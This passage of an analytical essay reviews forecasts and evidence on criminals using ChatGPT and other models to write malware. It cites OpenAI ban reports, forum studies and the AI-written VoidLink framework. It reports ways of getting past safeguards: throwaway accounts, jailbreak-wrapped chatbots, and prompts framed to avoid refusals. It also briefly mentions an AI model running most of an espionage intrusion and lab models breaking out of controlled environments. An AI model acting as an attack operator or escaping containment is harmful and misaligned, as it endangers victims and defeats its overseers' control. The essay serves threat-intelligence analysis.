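Blocking a user is also not always final. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes another Russian-speaking group, which OpenAI called ScopeCreep. Its members opened accounts with temporary email addresses and used each for a single conversation, in which they made a small improvement to their malware. A user who abandons every account after one conversation will rarely reach a limit on attempts. The group appears in OpenAI's June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which also covers a political commenting campaign that OpenAI linked to a marketing company in the Philippines. After OpenAI banned the campaign's accounts, the operators apparently tried several times to return. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign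 hijacking ChatGPT* reported that the company had blocked new registrations as well as banning the accounts of a scam network in Cambodia.

OpenAI's reports describe nothing like the signature Shykevich proposed. A lasting signature would be hard to make because criminals can rewrite code before using it, and these criminals were already combining pieces from several conversations. OpenAI instead compares activity in users' accounts with outside evidence. It connected the Russian-speaking accounts to criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. In a Chinese-language case from the same October report, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages.

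Investigators can sometimes start from an account and trace the malware. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes banning a few accounts with possible links to North Korea. Their users had asked ChatGPT to correct code that contained web addresses where malicious programs could be downloaded. OpenAI passed the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security companies' products now detect the programs. A signature would have helped investigators only after they had found the malware, whereas here OpenAI found it first, through the accounts.

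OpenAI chose which case studies to publish, as CPR chose which forum posts to report, and it has its own commercial interest in how they read. It found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the Russian-speaking criminals abilities they couldn't have got from public sources, but it says it can't verify what they did outside its platform. Its findings are still close to one of Shykevich's more modest claims. In a summary of the October report, OpenAI (2025) wrote that criminals "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", which is roughly what he meant by cost efficiency.

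His two remedies and OpenAI's measures against its own users don't affect people who use a different model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use several models at different stages of their work. The Chinese-language phishing group had looked into automating more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In February 2025, OpenAI described another set of accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a surveillance tool, which appeared to run on one of Meta's Llama models. The tool's code called the model through Ollama, a program that lets people run AI models on their own computers without an account that could be banned.

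## How his assessment changed after early 2023, and what happened

Two of Shykevich's forecasts from early 2023 had time frames. In January he told SC Media that the next "two-to-three months", until about early April, would bring "maybe more sophisticated things" and hacking campaigns that used ChatGPT. In February, according to Business24's version of the Insider article, he said he was worried about the future, which now seemed a year or two away instead of four or five. He was talking about the sophisticated malware and fake bank websites that ChatGPT couldn't yet help make, and he thought competition between AI companies might change that. This second forecast ran until about February 2025.

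By his own account, Shykevich's first assessment was wrong about malware. Late in 2023 he told Check Point that his team had seen criminals using AI to develop malware, but nothing better than a good programmer could write. He thought AI would soon make malware much more advanced, "but we're not there yet". Asked about the year's trends, especially those involving AI, he named AI last, after ransomware aimed at Linux servers, infected USB sticks and attacks that flood websites with traffic.

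He thought AI had made far more difference to phishing and deepfakes, which are fake pictures, videos or recordings of real people. He said it allowed an "unprecedented" level of sophistication because criminals could now write perfect emails in languages they didn't speak. He had moved close to Hutchins's view on malware, but they still disagreed about phishing.

His claim about phishing is plausible but hard to check. He had already told Insider that it was hard to tell whether ChatGPT had written a malicious email, and in another late-2023 interview with Check Point he called the tools for detecting AI-generated content "far from being accurate". He could see that phishing emails were improving, but he couldn't tell how many of the better ones came from a model. For the same reason, nobody can say whether his January forecast came true for phishing campaigns.

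In the same interview he suggested regulating deepfakes or watermarking them, which means marking them as AI-made. Watermarking resembles the digital signature he had proposed for ChatGPT's output, and it works only if the company behind the AI tool takes part. Shykevich seemed to accept that limit, since he asked only "the responsible ones" to do it. He also wanted AI companies to tell users when they adjust a model's answers, for instance to keep out explicit content. That might make the models easier to trust, but it would do little to stop criminals.

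Shykevich also appeared on an Infosecurity podcast to "dispel some of the myths around threat actors' use of AI", according to its listing on Podchaser. The listing doesn't name the myths, so it is unclear whether they included his statement about attackers with "zero knowledge in code".

### What Sophos and Trend Micro found on the forums

Two forum studies from later in 2023 support his revised view of malware. Sophos studied Exploit and XSS, used by experienced Russian-speaking criminals, and Breach Forums and Hackforums, whose members are generally less skilled. On two of the four forums, it found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period.

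Members of the two Russian-language forums mostly discussed what AI might do one day. On the other two, people posted code for keyloggers, infostealers and programs that control a victim's computer remotely. Sophos judged none of this malware new or sophisticated. Nearly all of it was in Python, like the scripts CPR had found in December 2022. Beginners often couldn't get past ChatGPT's refusals or understand the errors in the code they got. One decided to proceed "with baby steps", beginning with a script that saved an IP address to a text file.

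Sophos warned that these forums don't represent all criminals and that people might be using AI in attacks without admitting it. Some criminals were also afraid to use it. An Exploit member who suspected that Microsoft might learn from his queries said he would touch ChatGPT only "with heavy gloves".

Trend Micro concluded that AI had not disrupted the criminal underground as it had the technology industry. It based this on examples and did not count posts. It found that malware developers used ChatGPT much as other programmers did, to write short pieces of code that they built into their own programs. It also examined chatbots sold to criminals. WormGPT, which cost €100 a month and lasted from June to August 2023, was probably a custom model. Most of its rivals were probably ChatGPT or Bard with a ready-made jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

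Yet Trend Micro also concluded that "anyone with a broken moral compass" could now start creating malware without knowing how to code. Shykevich had said almost the same thing in December 2022, and Trend Micro's examples don't support the claim any better than CPR's did. The one program it describes as almost entirely ChatGPT's work inflated audience figures on the music site SoundCloud, and its author had to piece it together from the answers to separate prompts. Sophos found that beginners who tried to make malware often failed.

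### FunkSec and Shykevich's statements in 2025

FunkSec, a new ransomware group, was a stronger example of low-skilled criminals with working malware. In December 2024 it listed more than 85 victims, more than any other group, according to The Standard CIO (2025). Shykevich told the site that FunkSec blurred the line between political hacking and crime, and that it used AI and old data leaks to build its name. In *Meet FunkSec*, Check Point doubted the group's claims because much of the data the group published came from earlier political hacking campaigns, so the figure of 85 is poor evidence of how many organisations FunkSec attacked.

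At Check Point's 2025 conference in Vienna, Shykevich described the man behind FunkSec as "not very technical" and said he "recycled code from other ransomware and took a chance with AI", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Eye DeepSeek, Alibaba LLMs for Malware Development*. Check Point's analysts had spoken to the developer and tested his program, which did encrypt data and disrupt the machines it ran on.

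In February 2023, Shykevich gave a timeframe of two years for sophisticated malware. FunkSec appeared within that time, but its ransomware was crude. FunkSec better fits his earlier claim about people without skills, though the recycled code makes it hard to tell how much AI contributed.

He told the magazine that most language models were still "not great for malware development", but that they would improve because OpenAI and its competitors saw a huge market for programming tools. He expected less skilled criminals to benefit first. He also expected open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, to give malware developers an efficient alternative when commercial models refused their requests. Criminals seemed to be experimenting most with Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and one had used it to develop an infostealer.

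ITdaily, reporting from Check Point's conference, quotes a more dramatic statement about disinformation during the 2024 elections: "AI is being used as a weapon of war". Check Point blamed the disinformation mainly on groups in China, Russia and Iran. The article doesn't describe a particular campaign, but Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025) describes one by Pravda, a Russian-affiliated network that produced 3.6 million propaganda articles in 2024. Researchers found that leading chatbots echoed the network's narratives in 33% of responses.

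In late 2023 Shykevich assumed that Russia and China were exploring ways to manipulate AI models, though he admitted he had no proof. The Pravda case partly supports his assumption. But he had mentioned hackers changing the models, and Pravda only had to publish text where chatbots would find it.

*Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* summarises Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025). CPR's director, Lotem Finkelstein, signed the report's introduction. Shykevich spoke about criminals' use of AI at a Check Point webinar in May 2025, but that doesn't show what part he had in the report. The report's findings match his view from 2023. The summary calls AI-built malware "still maturing", while the report describes a busy trade in impersonation. Criminals could pay about $20,000 for an AI telephone system that held conversations in many languages. Scammers in Tbilisi,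 Georgia, had used deepfake videos of British celebrities to promote fake investments, and more than 6,000 people lost $35 million. It is unknown how much they would have lost without the videos.

### VoidLink

The sophisticated malware that Shykevich had been expecting appeared, as far as anyone knows, at the end of 2025. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on 13 January, describes a framework for keeping control of Linux computers, particularly cloud servers, after a break-in. A program on the victim's machine takes orders from the attacker's server. More than 30 plug-ins add functions such as stealing passwords. Rootkits hide the intrusion by interfering with the operating system. Check Point Research at first thought that a coordinated team had worked on the framework for months.

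A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that AI had written almost all of VoidLink, probably under one person's direction. The developer had left a folder on a server open to the internet. It contained the source code and files from TRAE, an AI programming tool that automatically records parts of its users' instructions.

The instructions, in Chinese, told the assistant to design the system and plan the work but not to write code or explain attack techniques. CPR thinks this was probably meant to get around the model's safeguards, though it may just have been an efficient way to begin. The plans divided the work among three teams and set out timetables, coding rules and tests. The assistant then wrote the program in stages.

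CPR thought the teams were fictional for several reasons. The plans had the uniform, exhaustive style of a language model. They covered up to 30 weeks of work, but CPR had watched the malware grow much faster. The earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and a test report dated 4 December described a working program of more than 88,000 lines. Someone had also uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal by then, so the developer's files aren't the only evidence of how early the program existed. The code followed the written rules very closely, and when CPR gave the same plans to a model in TRAE, it produced similar code.

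This combined evidence of AI authorship is much better than what CPR had in January 2023, when it relied on what forum members said about their own scripts. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*, which analyses leaked source code for the rootkits, calls CPR's evidence "compelling". Downing, in *VoidLink*, a study for the security company Ontinue, found labels and wordy debugging messages in the program that pointed to an AI coding tool.

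The evidence for a single developer is weaker. CPR called a single developer "likely" in its January report but dropped the word in its account two months later. According to CPR, the AI started from a small existing program and a design document, then rewrote the program completely.

Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, knows of several victims from September 2025 onwards, two months before the date on the first plan. It suggests that these victims were attacked with version 1.0 and that the leaked plans were for version 2.0. If so, the week in CPR's account was the time it took to rebuild a tool that someone was already using, which is still very fast for 88,000 lines of code. Talos thought a small team would struggle to do the work in two months without AI.

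Check Point Research had written in January that nobody had confirmed a real-world infection. The victims Talos found were mostly technology companies, with some in finance. But Talos couldn't rule out that the break-ins were authorised security exercises, because VoidLink records everything its operators do and lets supervisors watch, which most criminals don't need. The operators apparently didn't use AI to break in. They got in with passwords they already had or through flaws in server software.

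VoidLink came about nine months after the end of the period Shykevich had given in February 2023. In 2025 he said that less skilled criminals would be the first to make working malware with AI. Among the known cases he was right, since FunkSec came a year before VoidLink. CPR's VoidLink report doesn't quote him.

VoidLink also provides little evidence about what novices can do, because its developer knew what such a tool needed and how to manage a large programming project. *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI), nevertheless states that criminals "no longer need language, design, or programming skills". CPR's analysis suggests otherwise for advanced malware, since it found that VoidLink stood out because its developer combined AI with expertise.

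### What the forums miss

That analysis appears in Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), which also describes a serious weakness in forum monitoring. Most of the evidence researchers can observe comes from forum posts, written mainly by people who ask a model for malware as if they were using a search engine. More capable criminals "leave far fewer traces in open forums".

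CPR's January 2023 report and the studies by Sophos and Trend Micro had the same blind spot. It probably mattered less in 2023, because the models were too weak to build anything like VoidLink.

The digest recommends treating AI involvement in malware as "a default working assumption", even without visible signs of it. This is a useful reminder for investigators to consider the possibility, but it has no support as an estimate of how much malware AI writes, because one hidden case isn't enough to tell how many others there are. CPR also writes that AI's part in VoidLink was invisible until the developer's mistake exposed it. Downing's findings suggest that the program contained clues, though they may have been easier to notice once people suspected AI.

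The digest also includes early evidence on Shykevich's 2025 forecast about open-weight models. Criminals were trying them to avoid bans and restrictions, with disappointing results. Forum members estimated that a good private system would cost $5,000 to $50,000, and a seller of attack tools called running one "more of a burden than something productive". Most still preferred commercial models, and VoidLink's developer had used one too. Safeguards on commercial models therefore matter more than they would if criminals could easily switch to running their own models.

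### AI in live attacks

In March 2026, the digest reported only "early signs" of AI taking part in attacks as they happened. One of its main examples was RAPTOR, a legitimate tool for security researchers that criminals had been discussing. By July, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) said that AI "has crossed from assistant to operator" and "now runs the operation". It cited espionage campaigns linked to China and a criminal's breach of several Mexican government agencies, and said that ordinary criminals had also begun using AI this way.

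ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, supports the claim that AI can do most of the work. It describes a Chinese-backed group that used Anthropic's model Claude to carry out 80–90% of each operation, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points per intrusion. This may be one of the espionage campaigns CPR had in mind, in which case it corroborates CPR's example but isn't a new one.

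CPR's phrase "now runs the operation" makes attacks directed by AI sound typical. According to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026), the security company Malwarebytes found that the first confirmed attacks of this kind occurred in 2025, but that intrusions carried out by people at a keyboard "still dominated" that year.

Other cases from 2026 are closer to what Shykevich predicted for the spring of 2023. IBM found a criminal group using Slopoly, a program probably written by AI, to keep its access to a victim's network during a ransomware attack. Check Point Research reported that a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI tools to abuse login details for 600 FortiGate security devices in 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Trend Micro, which answered "No" in 2023, describes a move "from experimentation to industrialization"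 in its fourth study of the subject, *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*.

By September, Check Point Research was writing that the most important recent development had come "not from attackers but from the AI labs themselves", whose models had broken out of controlled environments. Two months later, attackers using AI broke into some of Check Point's own products. *AI-enabled campaign targets Check Point Security Management servers* (Jones, 2026) reported that the attackers had exploited critical vulnerabilities and compromised at least 22 organisations. The attacks came from 99 IP addresses and hit several industries and countries, according to *Check Point Security Management Servers Hacked in AI-Assisted Campaign* (Arghire, 2026). These figures don't measure how much of the work AI did.
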